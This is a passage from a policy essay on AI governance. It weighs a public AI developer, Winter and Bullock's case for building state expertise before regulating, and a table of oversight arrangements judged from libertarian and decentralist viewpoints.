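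A public developer would give the state real expertise, since its staff would train models themselves. It would also remove a check, because a government with its own frontier model would not have to ask anyone for access. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic for the use of Claude, and the refusal started a public argument. Publishing the weights would reduce this danger by giving everyone the same model, but it would also spread any dangerous skills the model had. A public developer would also be politically dependent. In July 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already promised to public broadcasters, and it could do the same to a public AI developer.

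### Expertise before rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) would postpone the choice among most of these designs. In *Radical Optionality*, they argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the institutions, flexible legal powers and access to information they would need to regulate well later. They say some government oversight is inevitable if AI transforms society within a decade, and that competent institutions take years to build.

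Winter and Bullock's main evidence is that governments have been bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. Detailed AI rules written today could become obsolete too, whereas people who can test models will stay useful. They therefore want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They think the stakes justify even a programme with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted and a 5 per cent chance of helping.

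That calculation treats the 95 per cent only as wasted money. Someone who fears the state will say that part of it is harm, because a later government could misuse the institutions. The break-even rule accounts for such harm by counting any rise in the risk from the state against the benefit. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect, but they do not explain why the institutions they want would be any easier to dismantle.

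The essay's reply to libertarians is that an unprepared government will regulate anyway, and badly. The Fable 5 order, which came two months after the essay was published, is a good example, though the problem was more a lack of procedure than a lack of experts. The proposal would therefore be stronger if it also required the government to consult any experts it gains and set an end date for any new legal power.

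### Who could accept these arrangements?

For each arrangement, the table gives a rough judgement of how much expertise the state needs to make it work and how a consistent libertarian or decentralist would probably see it.

| Arrangement | State expertise needed | Libertarian | Decentralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Little to run them, more to use the information | Tolerable as a general rule | Good, if the public can read the reports |
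| Optional private verifiers | Some, to judge the verifiers | The easiest to accept | Acceptable if there are many verifiers |
| Veto with a procedure | A great deal | Unacceptable | Unacceptable in one agency's hands |
| Embedded evaluators | Some, to act on what they find | Acceptable by contract | Acceptable if they publish |
| Law-following models | A great deal, or a trusted outside tester | Welcome as a limit on government | Welcome, but no use against open weights |
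| Equal outside access | Some, to learn which models exist | Unacceptable, because it overrides property | The most attractive, apart from the danger of misuse |
| Public developer | A great deal | Unacceptable | Acceptable only with open weights |

Every arrangement needs some expertise outside the developers, and most need the state to have at least part of it. Optional verifiers require the least from officials day to day, but the commission that licenses them must be able to recognise a bad verifier. This is awkward for libertarians who want private governance to replace public capacity, because private governance still depends on a small amount of that capacity.

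A libertarian who rejects every new compulsory rule could accept only voluntary certification, evaluators admitted by contract, and limits on the government's own use of AI. A libertarian closer to Hayek, who accepts general rules that people know beforehand, could add disclosure laws. Ball's proposal comes closest to satisfying both, but under it the legislature takes away a victim's right to sue, which a strict libertarian should also dislike.

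Decentralists have a different difficulty, because most of these arrangements leave a few companies building the most powerful models and merely add people to watch them. Equal access and open public models would spread the capability itself, but also the means of attack. Buterin accepted that some public power might be necessary as long as no single body held it. A veto requiring agreement from two or three independent bodies would come closer to his position than Amodei's federal agency, but it would be slower to use in an emergency.
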